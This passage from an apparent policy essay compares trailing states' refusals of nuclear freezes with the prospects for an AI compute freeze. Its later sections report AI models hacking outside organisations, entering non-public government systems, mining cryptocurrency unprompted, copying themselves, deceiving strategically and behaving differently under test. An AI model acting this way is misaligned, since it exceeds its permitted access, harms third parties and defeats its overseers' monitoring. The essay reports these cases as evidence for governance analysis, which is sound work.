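Chinese diplomats made the same argument in private, which makes it less likely to have been only propaganda. In *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* (1963), the American ambassador, John Cabot, reports a meeting with his Chinese counterpart, Wang Bingnan. Wang said that the treaty made American weapons legal while restricting other countries. He also objected to Kennedy dividing countries into responsible and irresponsible ones, and said that nobody could settle a major international question without China. Cabot answered that the treaty was a first step and that general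 disarmament was impossible without verification.

The alternative China offered is weaker evidence of its good faith. In a letter to all heads of government, printed in Peking Review (1963), Zhou proposed that every country destroy its nuclear weapons. As first steps, countries would end all tests, including underground ones, and close their military bases abroad. China had no bombs and few if any foreign bases, so it would have given up much less than the United States.

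China also had an ally that claimed to protect it. The Press' *'China's Economy Not Ready For Atom Bombs'* (1963) quotes a Soviet statement that China's leaders could make their attacks only because Soviet power kept their country safe. But Beijing no longer trusted that protection. According to Time's *The Nonsigners*, China accused Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev of breaking a promise to help it build the bomb. Beijing had also warned Moscow in several memoranda not to give up, on China's behalf, its right to make nuclear weapons, according to a summary in the University of Maryland archive. When Chinese radio accused the superpowers of working together to "bind China hand and foot", the State Department called the charge propaganda, NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge* reported. Coe and Vaynman's later argument about superpower collusion lends the charge some plausibility.

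China exploded its first nuclear bomb on 16 October 1964. It said it wanted to break the nuclear monopoly, and promised never to use nuclear weapons first. It never signed the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980.

More than a hundred states signed the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, including India, but China refused. Neither country had the bomb in August 1963, and the treaty would have preserved the nuclear powers' lead over both. But China was 14 months from a test, while India was years away.

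### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United States defended the NPT, which opened for signature in 1968, by arguing that the spread of nuclear weapons would "diminish the security of all nations", an argument Nye later developed. The quotation comes from an American explanation of the draft treaty, published by the National Security Archive.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty preserved the largest lead of the five cases. It recognised as nuclear powers only the states that had exploded a device before 1 January 1967. In return, Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race at an early date and on nuclear disarmament. The preamble, as reproduced by the International Peace Institute (2010), also promises an end to the arms race "at the earliest possible date". Neither passage sets a deadline, so nobody could easily prove that the nuclear powers had broken their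 commitment, although anyone could check whether the other states had kept their promise to give up nuclear weapons.

China tested its first bomb 26 months before the NPT's cutoff for recognition as a nuclear power. If it had abandoned its bomb in 1963, as both superpowers wished, it could have joined the treaty only as a state without nuclear weapons. The treaty therefore gave the highest status to a country that had defied an earlier attempt to hold it back. An AI freeze could have a similar effect if governments announced the baseline long in advance, because trailing states would hurry to train larger models before the deadline.

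China nevertheless stayed out for almost 24 years. It joined in March 1992, when membership allowed it to keep its arsenal. The end of the Cold War may have mattered too, and France, another nuclear power that had stayed out, joined in the same year. But China never had to decide whether to accept the terms offered to India, which required renouncing the bomb. In the Foreign Ministry's 2023 *Statement by Director-General of the Department of Arms*, a Chinese official said that China understood the "keen aspiration" of states without nuclear weapons for disarmament. The official was speaking for a country ahead of those states, whereas Zhou had spoken as one of the states that were behind.

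India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Negotiating the CTBT*, an essay by Ghose, India's chief negotiator on the later test ban, quotes 1995 remarks by foreign minister Pranab Mukherjee. He recalled that India and other developing countries had wanted a balance of duties, in which states without nuclear weapons would not seek them and states with them would neither improve them nor build more, but said that "this balance was never honoured".

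Most governments joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty anyway, and it had 191 parties as of January 2021, according to the No More Hiroshima & Nagasaki Museum. But they haven't been content. The United Nations notes that the review conferences of 2015 and 2022 both ended without an agreed final document. Tannenwald argued that resentment has made the treaty harder to strengthen but has not destroyed it.

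### India and the comprehensive test ban

India was the first country to call for a halt to nuclear testing. On 1 March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive dust. A month later, the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a "standstill agreement" on such explosions. India sent the text of his speech to the United Nations, and it appears in the *Fourth Report of the Disarmament Commission* (1954). Nehru wanted the standstill to begin even if limits on making and stockpiling the weapons had to wait, and he spoke of a destructive force "which menaces all alike".

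India was a trailing state asking for a freeze that would preserve the leaders' advantage. The United States and the Soviet Union had both tested thermonuclear devices, while India had no nuclear weapons. Nehru accepted this inequality for the time being because the tests were already hurting bystanders, many of them in Asia. A month later, in *Atomic energy can be used for peaceful purposes*, Nehru (1954) discussed the risks of unequal international control of atomic energy.

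Britain, which trailed the two superpowers and was working on its own hydrogen bomb, was less enthusiastic. When a member of parliament asked whether the government would support the standstill, the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, replied that the question did not yet arise (UK Parliament, 1955). Britain tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1957.

By 1996, the Conference on Disarmament, the main forum for negotiating disarmament treaties, had drafted a ban on all nuclear explosions, including those underground. A supporter quoted by the Acronym Institute said in January that it would "help make nuclear war less likely". Under the ban, the nuclear powers would keep their arsenals and past test data, along with laboratories that could use both to improve their weapons by computer simulation.

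India rejected the draft Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT). Its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, complained to the Conference on Disarmament on 20 June that the draft banned only explosions and set no timetable for disarmament. She noted that some countries had kept testing during the negotiations, partly to collect data for simulations. "This was not the CTBT that India envisaged in 1954", she said.

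Ghose also gave a reason unrelated to fairness. She said that countries around India were continuing their weapons programmes, openly or secretly, and that India could not accept limits on its own capability unless others agreed to eliminate theirs. RFE/RL (1996) reported that the American ambassador, Stephen Ledogar, called India "insincere" and said it opposed the treaty only to keep its nuclear option. He was right that India wanted the option, since Ghose had almost said so herself. But it doesn't follow that India was insincere about disarmament, because a government can want everyone to disarm and still refuse to give up its own option while others keep their weapons.

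The academic article *India and the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* attributes India's change of mind since 1954 mainly to the "politics of national security and survival". Neither China nor Pakistan had the bomb in 1954, but by 1996 China had been a nuclear power for three decades and Pakistan was close to becoming one.

The negotiators also tried pressure. Under their draft, the treaty would take effect only when 44 named states, including India, had ratified it. India's representative, Prakash Shah, called this "implied coercion" at a briefing (United Nations, *India Press Conference*, 1996). The clause came too late to have caused India's refusal. The foreign minister, Gujral, told parliament that it appeared on 28 June, eight days after Ghose's speech and two days after India had withdrawn its stations from the planned monitoring network (*Statement re: Comprehensive Test Ban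 Treaty*, 1996). But the clause may have made India more obstructive. Gujral said that India had warned it would oppose any wording that put an obligation on it, and India went on to block the text in Geneva rather than just declining to sign.

Supporters then took the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September by 158 votes to 3. Shah said afterwards, in the United Nations' *Press Conference Sponsored by India* (1996), that almost every non-aligned country that spoke had shared India's objections. If so, many governments voted for a treaty they thought unfair. Most of them had no weapons to test and no plans to build any, so the unfairness did them little harm. India's refusal was enough to keep the treaty from taking effect, because the treaty's supporters had made India's ratification a requirement.

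In 1996 China did the opposite of what it had done in 1963. It tested a bomb on 29 July and announced that it would stop testing the next day. According to Our China Story's *Chinese government suspended nuclear testing*, the government's statement mentioned that more than 30 years of work had given China a small but effective nuclear force. The Chinese Foreign Ministry recalls that in September China became the second country to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, after the United States. This was partly consistent with its earlier position, since the new treaty banned underground tests, which Zhou had criticised the 1963 treaty for leaving out. But by then China also had its own test data, so Zhou's 1963 objection to the nuclear powers now applied to China as well.

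India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998 and then declared that it would stop testing. It never signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but it accepted the treaty's limit in practice once it had carried out the tests it wanted.

### Pakistan and the fissile material cut-off

Nuclear weapons need highly enriched uranium or plutonium. For three decades, governments have discussed a treaty that would stop countries from producing more of either for weapons. Supporters argue that it would limit arsenals everywhere and leave less material for terrorists to steal. In its usual form, the treaty would let countries keep the material they already have, so it would work much like a compute halt.

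A made-up example shows why a trailing state might object to a cut-off. Suppose one country has enough material for 500 warheads, its rival has enough for 100, and each adds enough for ten more every year. A cut-off today would keep the ratio at 5 to 1. After a decade without a treaty, they would have enough for 600 and 200, a ratio of 3 to 1.

Pakistan objects that a fissile material cut-off would preserve the advantage of India and the larger nuclear powers. In *Statement by Permanent Representative of Pakistan to the UN in Geneva*, Ahmad (2025) said the proposal would "perpetuate existing asymmetries" because it leaves out stocks that could produce thousands of new weapons. He added that the major military powers support only proposals that require them to give up nothing. An earlier Pakistani diplomat, quoted by Dawn, said a cut-off would permanently freeze his country's strategic disadvantage,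 and that nuclear cooperation in the region was already widening the gap in stockpiles.

Some support for the claim that a cut-off requires little sacrifice from its advocates comes from India, which had itself sponsored the idea with Canada. At the press conference in September 1996, Ghose said that the nuclear powers had stopped producing fissile material because there was already too much of it.

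The Conference on Disarmament works by consensus, so a single member can block a negotiation. Pakistan has blocked talks on a treaty to ban the production of fissile material for weapons since 2009, and has kept producing the material. It has proposed a treaty that would also cover existing stocks. Explaining a UN vote in 2025, Pakistan said that a treaty limited to future production would be a "non-starter" and that the agreed basis for the talks had outlived its usefulness. Nobody knows whether it would sign a treaty that did cover stocks, because the states with the largest stocks haven't offered one.

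The same dispute exists among the recognised nuclear powers. CISS (2026), a Pakistani research centre, summarises a speech at the Conference on Disarmament in which the American representative pressed for an agreement with China. He or she complained that China was the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers without a moratorium on producing weapons material, and warned that it might match the United States in four or five years. The four powers that have stopped have large stocks or all the material they think they need, while China is still building up its arsenal. The warning about parity shows that the speech expressed concern about losing a lead as well as about nuclear danger.

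### Why some states accepted and others refused

| Limit | Danger claimed | Lead that would remain | Trailing states' answer | What they did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Atomic war, with no defence against it | American bombs and know-how until controls worked | Soviet Union: one-sided; ban the bomb first | Tested a bomb in 1949 |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Nuclear war and the spread of weapons | Stockpiles, old test data, underground tests | China: a fraud. India and most others signed | China tested in 1964 |
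| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | More nuclear states, so more risk of war | Five arsenals, with no date for disarmament | Most joined. China and India stayed out | China joined in 1992 as a nuclear power; India never did |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1996 | New weapons and nuclear war | Arsenals, test data and simulation | India refused. China signed | India tested in 1998, then stopped |
| Fissile material cut-off | Bigger arsenals and theft | Existing stocks | Pakistan: freezes its disadvantage | Blocks talks and goes on producing |

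Both the states that accepted nuclear freezes and those that refused them saw nuclear weapons as dangerous. The Soviet Union, China, India and Pakistan all described the weapons as a threat and called for their elimination, but they disagreed with the leaders about where the threat came from. In a 1964 statement, China argued that the longer the United States and its partners held on to their monopoly, the greater the danger of nuclear war. On that view, a rule preserving the monopoly makes the danger worse. China is also the only case where weaker fear may have played a part. It called the bomb "a paper tiger" in the same statement, and Moscow accused it of being ready to risk a world nuclear war, according to an American analysis in the National Security Archive.

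Alliance guarantees partly explain why some trailing states accepted the freezes. West Germany and Japan joined the NPT under American protection. But a guarantee works only if the protected state trusts it. In 1963, China was formally a Soviet ally and France an American one, yet both refused the partial test ban. In 1996, reporters asked India's diplomats about reports that other governments might help with its nuclear security. Arundhati Ghose, one of the diplomats, replied that eliminating nuclear weapons would be the best guarantee.

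These cases are the wrong ones for judging whether pressure works. It has a poor record in them, but states that gave way to it would appear here only among the many that signed quietly. India's case does show that threatening a determined state can turn it from a non-signatory into an active opponent.

Several trailing states may have changed course because they had already caught up. China joined the NPT and signed the comprehensive test ban only after it had an arsenal, and India gave up further tests only after carrying out its own. But this can't explain why more than 180 states without nuclear weapons joined the NPT, most of which never tried to catch up.

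The threshold for accepting a freeze helps to reconcile these facts. With a catastrophe again worth 0, a state with no weapons programme might value racing successfully at 51 and a freeze at 50, so it would accept a freeze once the risk of catastrophe reached about 2%. A state close to a bomb might value them at 80 and 50, which would raise the threshold to almost 38%. Once it had the bomb, the values might be 72 and 70, and the threshold would fall to about 3%. Resistance would then be strongest among states that have a programme well under way but trail a rival, as the Soviet Union did in 1946, China in 1963 and India in 1996, and as Pakistan does today.

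Fair terms may matter as well. India ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires every member to destroy its stocks, in the same month that it refused the test ban. In June, Ghose had cited the chemical and biological treaties as the right way to ban a weapon. India later admitted to having a chemical arsenal and had destroyed it by 2009. The test ban did not bind everyone in this way, and India refused it even though it would have meant giving up only a possible weapon. But chemical weapons also mattered much less to India's security than nuclear weapons did, and the comparison can't separate the two reasons.

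Five cases can't settle the matter, especially since they all concern one technology. They aren't independent, because China's bomb influenced India's decisions and India's influenced Pakistan's. The selection includes only cases where someone objected, which makes refusal look more common than it is. The sources are mostly official statements, written to persuade. Nuclear war did not follow any of these refusals, but that doesn't prove refusing was safe, since the world may have been lucky.

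### How far the cases apply to AI

By this reasoning, China is in the most resistant position in AI as well, because it has a large programme, is months behind, and has some hope of catching up. India and Brazil look more like the non-aligned states of 1996, and might complain about the terms but still sign. That would be a problem for advocates of a freeze, which can work without Brazil but probably not without China.

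However, the refusers' best argument is weaker against an AI freeze because the danger is different. Nuclear weapons threatened China because an enemy might use them, and China could reduce that threat by getting its own. China said in 1964 that the nuclear powers would be less haughty once their opponents had the bomb too. If the danger is that nobody can control an advanced AI system, a second such system in Beijing would not protect China from the first one in California and would be another source of the same danger. China's old argument still applies to AI as a weapon or a means of domination, so a government that fears both dangers has reasons both to accept a freeze and to refuse one.

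Fallout is the closest nuclear parallel to loss of control because it came from the technology itself, with no enemy involved, and drifted across borders. In 1954 India, a trailing state, asked for a freeze, and the powers ahead of it hesitated. If loss of control were as evident as the injuries of the Japanese fishermen, India's conduct then might be a better guide than its conduct in 1996. But fallout didn't persuade China to accept a freeze in 1963, when it feared the United States more.

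AI capability is also harder to measure than a nuclear arsenal. Seismologists can detect an underground explosion, and a given amount of plutonium makes about as many bombs next year as today, but better methods keep increasing what the same chips can do. Ghose's objection to laboratory work would therefore be stronger for AI. A nuclear power that could no longer test could improve its weapons only slowly, but an AI developer might keep making large advances under a compute halt, and the state with nine times as many chips could try more ideas.

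Trailing states may find an AI freeze harder to accept than a nuclear one mainly because a state can have enough nuclear weapons. China signed the comprehensive test ban with a few hundred warheads, when the United States and Russia each had thousands, because a small force that could survive an attack was enough to deter one. It didn't need parity to feel that it had caught up. An economy or army that runs on AI may never have enough computing power, since more keeps being useful. If so, a trailing state could keep gaining capability for years without ever having enough to stop as easily as China and India stopped testing.

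In the same speech about the fissile material treaty, Ahmad also said that developing countries face both "exclusion from shaping norms" on military AI and exposure to the effects of an unregulated race. His government has blocked a nuclear limit that it considers unfair, but he asked for rules on AI, made at the United Nations with developing countries taking part.

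## What evidence of danger a trailing state could believe

The states that refused nuclear freezes never doubted that nuclear weapons were dangerous, because the United States had destroyed two cities with them. No loss of control over an AI system has yet caused a catastrophe. The case for an AI freeze therefore rests on forecasts, laboratory tests and smaller incidents, many of them at American companies. Since a trailing state will give little weight to the leader's claims, it needs evidence that it can check itself or that comes from people with no stake in the American lead.

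### Why a rival's offer looks worse

Reactive devaluation is the tendency to think less of a proposal because a rival made it. Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues at Stanford University demonstrated it near the end of the Cold War by asking American pedestrians about a plan for nuclear disarmament. Under the plan, the United States and the Soviet Union would halve their long-range weapons at once and eliminate the rest of their nuclear weapons over about 15 years. The researchers changed only who they said had proposed it.

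When researchers attributed a nuclear disarmament proposal to President Reagan, 90% of respondents thought it favoured the United States or treated both sides evenly. The share was 80% when they attributed it to unnamed policy analysts, and 44% when they attributed it to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who had actually proposed it.

Another study was based on a dispute at Stanford, where students wanted the university to sell its shares in companies that did business in South Africa. One plan was to sell some of the shares immediately, and the other was to set a deadline for selling all of them if apartheid continued. When neither plan was imminent, 69% of students called the immediate sale the bigger concession. The share was 85% among students who heard that the university was about to adopt the deadline, and 40% among those who heard that it was about to adopt the immediate sale.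 So people can value an offer less simply because the other side has made it.

Some of this discount is reasonable. A government rarely proposes a treaty it expects to lose from, so a rival's authorship is weak evidence that the terms favour the rival. But the pedestrians had the terms in front of them, and authorship alone probably should not have changed so many of their judgements. They were also ordinary citizens judging who would benefit from a plan, whereas a government deciding on an AI freeze has specialists and must also judge whether the danger exists. The experiments therefore show that authorship can matter a great deal, but not how much it would matter to the Chinese government.

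The result for the unnamed analysts should encourage advocates of a freeze. Support for the plan was 10 points lower when it was attributed to them than when it was attributed to Reagan, and 46 points lower when it was attributed to Gorbachev. If governments react at all similarly, a plan from a third party could keep most of the trust it would lose if it came from a rival. American officials have instead stressed that their AI rules are American. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent doubted in May that there would be any AI talks if China were ahead. He said that the United States would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the guardrails and then roll them out to the world.

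### How arms-control ideas reached Moscow

But rivals can come to share a theory that one of them invented. The political scientist Emanuel Adler describes a case in *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), a study of epistemic communities. These are networks of experts who agree on how something works, what counts as evidence about it, and what governments should do.

Adler's community consisted of American physicists, economists and strategists at places such as RAND, Harvard and MIT. Around 1960, they worked out the theory that two enemies could make war less likely by limiting the weapons that tempted either side to strike first. Surprisingly, this meant that missile defences could be dangerous. A country that believed it could block a weakened counterattack might be more willing to attack, and its rival would build more missiles to get through.

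The ideas then needed the support of governments. Members of the group advised or joined the Kennedy administration, and politicians adopted the ideas that suited their purposes. American scientists also explained the theory to Soviet colleagues, including at the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs had met since 1957. When Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, argued against missile defences at a summit in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, angrily rejected the idea that defending one's people could be wrong. Five years later, the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited such defences.

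The case is relevant to AI because nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so the experts had to rely on models and arguments, as researchers who study loss of control still partly do. But persuasion may not be the only reason Soviet leaders accepted a treaty that limited both sides' missile defences. They also had reason to fear that the United States would build better defences than theirs, so the treaty protected them in a field where they expected to fall behind. States probably accept an idea more readily when it is also in their interest.

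An AI community of this kind already exists. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together Chinese and Western scientists since 2023, including Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University and the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on red lines for AI systems. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Other red lines covered seeking power, helping people build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks, and deceiving developers.

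These statements show that scientists in both countries can describe the danger in the same words. They are weaker evidence of how large the danger is, because the signatories had already chosen to attend a conference on AI safety. The signatories also speak for themselves, not for their governments. Adler's process took about 12 years from theory to treaty, which may be far too long for AI.

### What a state can check

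Evidence is convincing when it would be unlikely to appear if there were no danger. The table extends the earlier example of a trailing state that puts the chance of a serious shared danger at 20%. The probabilities are illustrative. The last column shows what the state's estimate should be after seeing each piece of evidence alone.

| Evidence | What the state must take on trust | Chance of seeing it if the danger is real | Chance of seeing it otherwise | New estimate |
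|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's warning | The company's honesty and judgement | 90% | 80% | 22% |
| An outside investigation | The investigator, and the records the company released | 80% | 40% | 33% |
| An international assessment | The experts' reading of the research | 75% | 25% | 43% |
| A test repeated on the state's own models | That the test measures the danger | 80% | 10% | 67% |
| An incident of its own | Its own account of what went wrong | 60% | 3% | 83% |

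The order is approximate. An investigation may establish in detail what happened in one case, while an assessment covers more research but may omit the newest models.

A state also shouldn't count the same evidence several times. Suppose a company reports an incident, an outside group investigates it, and an international panel cites the investigation. If the three were independent, they would raise the state's estimate from 20% to about 63%, but they all describe one event, so the correct figure is much lower.

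### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had hacked the systems of outside organisations. OpenAI's case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. According to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), both companies paused training on their new models and largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards.

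These disclosures are better evidence than a general warning about the future because they describe events that happened, and a company has little reason to invent an incident that gets it into trouble. The Center for American Progress reports that state attorneys general opened investigations into OpenAI over the attack and that members of Congress demanded hearings. It is also harder to suspect a company of talking about danger to advertise its products when it admits that it failed to contain one of them.

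METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reported on the Hugging Face incident. METR doesn't sell models, so its account is harder to dismiss as marketing than OpenAI's. But a Chinese official might still distrust METR because it is American. Even an official who trusted it completely could wonder what evidence it had been unable to see, since outside investigators usually depend on a company for access to the logs and the model.

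Hugging Face provides a partial check because, as the victim of the attack, it has records that the attacker's developer doesn't control. A photograph in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) shows the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefing the UN Security Council on the risks of AI on 23 September. China has a permanent seat on the council, so its diplomats could hear from both sides of the incident.

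Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who directs a research centre at Georgetown University, called the attack "by far the most visceral evidence we have so far" of what losing control could look like. She thinks the United States could influence China a great deal just by honestly showing what it observes and how it responds. The Center for American Progress recommended opening the September talks with a technical briefing on the incident, where Chinese officials could ask questions. They could request a particular log or a missing detail, so they would not have to rely entirely on what the company chose to publish.

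Even a convincing account of the incident might not persuade China to limit its own laboratories. The Center for American Progress suggests that the Communist Party thinks it has Chinese developers under control and sees the greatest danger in an American company rushing out a model under pressure from investors. On that view, an escape from an American laboratory is an argument for slowing down American laboratories. To support a joint freeze, the evidence has to show that the danger comes from the technology itself and would arise in Chinese laboratories too.

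There is some evidence of danger that a trailing state could believe. At the end of 2025, a team at the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an AI agent called ROME had used computing power during training to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. The developers found out because the company's security systems flagged unusual traffic from its own servers. The incident did little harm, but China didn't have to rely on an American report of it.

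Other trailing states have had incidents caused by the leader's models. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), OpenAI said that during an internal exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any individual's records. Australian officials could in principle compare OpenAI's account with their own logs.

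A state would find an AI incident of its own more persuasive than any other evidence, but nobody can plan for one that would serve as a warning. A small incident may look like an ordinary software fault, and a large one may be the catastrophe the freeze was meant to prevent.

### International assessments

The International AI Safety Report is the best-known attempt at an assessment that no single country controls. Bengio led more than 100 experts in writing its second edition, which appeared in February 2026. They concluded that AI systems then lacked the abilities needed to escape human control on a catastrophic scale but were improving in relevant ways, and that experts disagreed widely about how likely such an outcome was. They also warned that some models can detect tests and behave differently during them, which makes the results less reliable.

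About 30 countries and international organisations backed the report, including China, but the United States, which had supported the first edition, did not. This makes the report more useful to a sceptical trailing state, because nobody can easily dismiss it as an instrument of American policy. However, it also means the leader's government has declined to endorse the main international statement of the danger. According to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), President Trump called fears of extinction from AI a "hoax" in September. A trailing state is unlikely to feel obliged to fear AI more than the American president does.

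The report has two further weaknesses as evidence for a freeze. It came out five months before the July disclosures, and a yearly review of such a fast-moving field will often be out of date. It also relies mainly on published research, so it can't cover what companies have seen in models they haven't released.

Countries such as India and Brazil may give more weight to the United Nations than to a group led by one Canadian scientist. In 2025, the General Assembly established a 40-member scientific panel on AI. China also wants the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance, as its foreign ministry repeated in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The panel can draw on experts from many countries, but it would have the same difficulty judging unreleased models.

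### What China has found for itself

Chinese institutions have published their own descriptions of the danger. TC260, a national standards committee, released the third edition of China's AI safety governance framework in September 2026, a few days after Beijing rejected Amodei's proposal for a slowdown. The News International reports that the framework covers autonomous agents, cyber threats from frontier models, and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system upgrades itself. Gabriel Wagner, who researches Chinese AI policy, sees "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government.

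The framework's treatment of self-improvement resembles one of the red lines that Chinese and Western scientists agreed on in Beijing two and a half years earlier. Adler's theory would predict that ideas spread from experts to governments in this way, but the resemblance doesn't prove that the scientists influenced the framework, since Chinese officials could have picked up the same concern from the news.

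The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, has written a more detailed framework with the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece posted by a security institute in Geneva, points out that the framework calls for developers to test models for extreme risks before release. The piece also finds that China, South Korea and the drafters of an American bill all look for the most dangerous systems at about 10^26 operations of training compute. That is 100 times the limit at which MIRI's proposed treaty would forbid training, so their agreement on which models need attention is still far from an agreement on a ban.

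At the end of 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China also tested whether two models could make working copies of themselves on a computer. Alibaba's Qwen model succeeded in 90% of attempts and Meta's Llama model in 50%. The researchers concluded that both had crossed a red line. The models were following instructions and had software that helped them use the computer, so the test didn't show that they would try to escape. But the Qwen result came from a Chinese university's test of a Chinese model and didn't rely on any American company.

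In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of a range of models under its framework, which uses yellow lines for early warnings and red lines for intolerable risks. None of the models crossed a red line. Some reasoning models crossed the yellow lines for copying themselves or strategic deception, but none did for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research.

A test that can raise a state's estimate of the danger can also lower it. In the table's example, a dangerous result on the state's own models raises the estimate from 20% to 67%. If the same test finds nothing dangerous, the estimate should fall to about 5%. An American government that encouraged China to test its own models would have to accept that some results might weaken the case for a freeze. But the Shanghai results are now well over a year old, and a reassuring test of a weaker model is only weak evidence about a stronger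 one.

A trailing state may also not yet be able to reproduce the leader's evidence. Chinese evaluators can't test an unreleased American model the way American evaluators can download and test DeepSeek's models. If the danger appears at a certain level of capability and China is eight months behind, Chinese laboratories will encounter it about eight months after American ones. In May, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) expected that Chinese models would soon match the capabilities and risks of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades.

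Because of this delay, a halt that froze both countries at their current capabilities as soon as American laboratories found a danger might keep Chinese models from ever becoming capable enough to show it. China would then have to take the United States' word for as long as the halt lasted. A common ceiling would let Chinese laboratories approach the same level and check for themselves, but it would also create a second set of dangerous systems. Alternatively, the United States could let Chinese experts test its model in a secure facility.

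Before the September talks, the state broadcaster China Central Television published a post that observers widely read as Beijing's conditions. The first was to separate genuine security threats from technological competition. The second was for the United States to show that its rules bind its own companies, and the broadcaster asked whether firms such as Anthropic should first undergo third-party audits. It also raised the possibility of jointly testing capabilities that could cause serious harm.

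The Center for American Progress argues that the United States already mostly meets the second condition, citing the investigations of OpenAI and an Illinois law that requires independent audits of frontier models. This is generous, because the audits don't begin until January 2028 and the federal framework for examining models before release is secret. American officials may have good evidence about the newest models, but Chinese officials have no way to inspect it.

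### The Super Intelligence Dialogue

Trump and Xi gave their governments a channel for sharing such evidence when they met in Washington in late September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which describe a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the next exchange would take place by November. China called it an AI dialogue and said the next exchange would take place in November.

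Neither statement mentioned a slowdown or explained how the channel would work. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes reported that by mid-November the governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff it or what should happen after an alert. Nobody outside could tell, for example, whether a model's unplanned access to a foreign health statistics service would justify using the channel. Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

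On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also said the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is less clear whether the dialogue took place. Two days earlier, the governments had announced no date for a separate session, and they don't appear to have reported one since. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In the Chinese foreign ministry's account, Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, but EconoTimes'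 *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) found no specific safety mechanism in that account. The same day, Trump said he opposed global regulation that could stifle the technology.

The clearest result concerned weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement afterwards that the leaders had agreed AI should not launch major military actions without human involvement. Xi and President Biden had reached a similar understanding about nuclear weapons in 2024. The new one is broader, but neither leader had to believe anything new about AI to accept it, since both already wanted to keep command of their own armed forces.

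In the same interview, Bessent said that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their technological lead. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Any alert China received through the new channel would come from a government openly trying to stay ahead.

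An alert is also only a warning from an interested party unless the receiver can check something in it. A message that an American model has behaved dangerously would belong at the top of the table, with a company's warning. If it included technical traces of the model's activity, Chinese engineers could search their own networks for them, and the alert could lead them to evidence of an incident in China.

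### When evidence spreads the danger

The most convincing evidence can be dangerous to share. A detailed account of how a model broke out of its test environment may help someone else's model do the same. Tests of whether a model can help make biological weapons contain questions and answers that no government wants to publish. Rivals may also try harder to build a capability once they know it is possible.

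Evidence of danger may also make the race look more valuable. A Chinese general who learns that an American model can break into well-defended computers learns both that such models are hard to contain and that they would be useful in a war. In the earlier example, a trailing state needed a risk above 14% to accept a tolerable second place. If the evidence also raised the value of a successful race from 58 to 70, the required risk would be about 29%. The state would then still reject the freeze after a briefing that doubled its estimate of the risk from 10% to 20%.

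Arms controllers have dealt with a similar problem by sharing measurements without sharing designs. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site. They learned how well their instruments could estimate the explosion's power without learning how the bomb was built. For AI, visiting experts might run their own tests on a model inside its owner's facility, then leave with the scores but not the model. The owner would still worry that the visitors had learned something about the model's abilities, and the visitors would worry that they had been given a weaker version.

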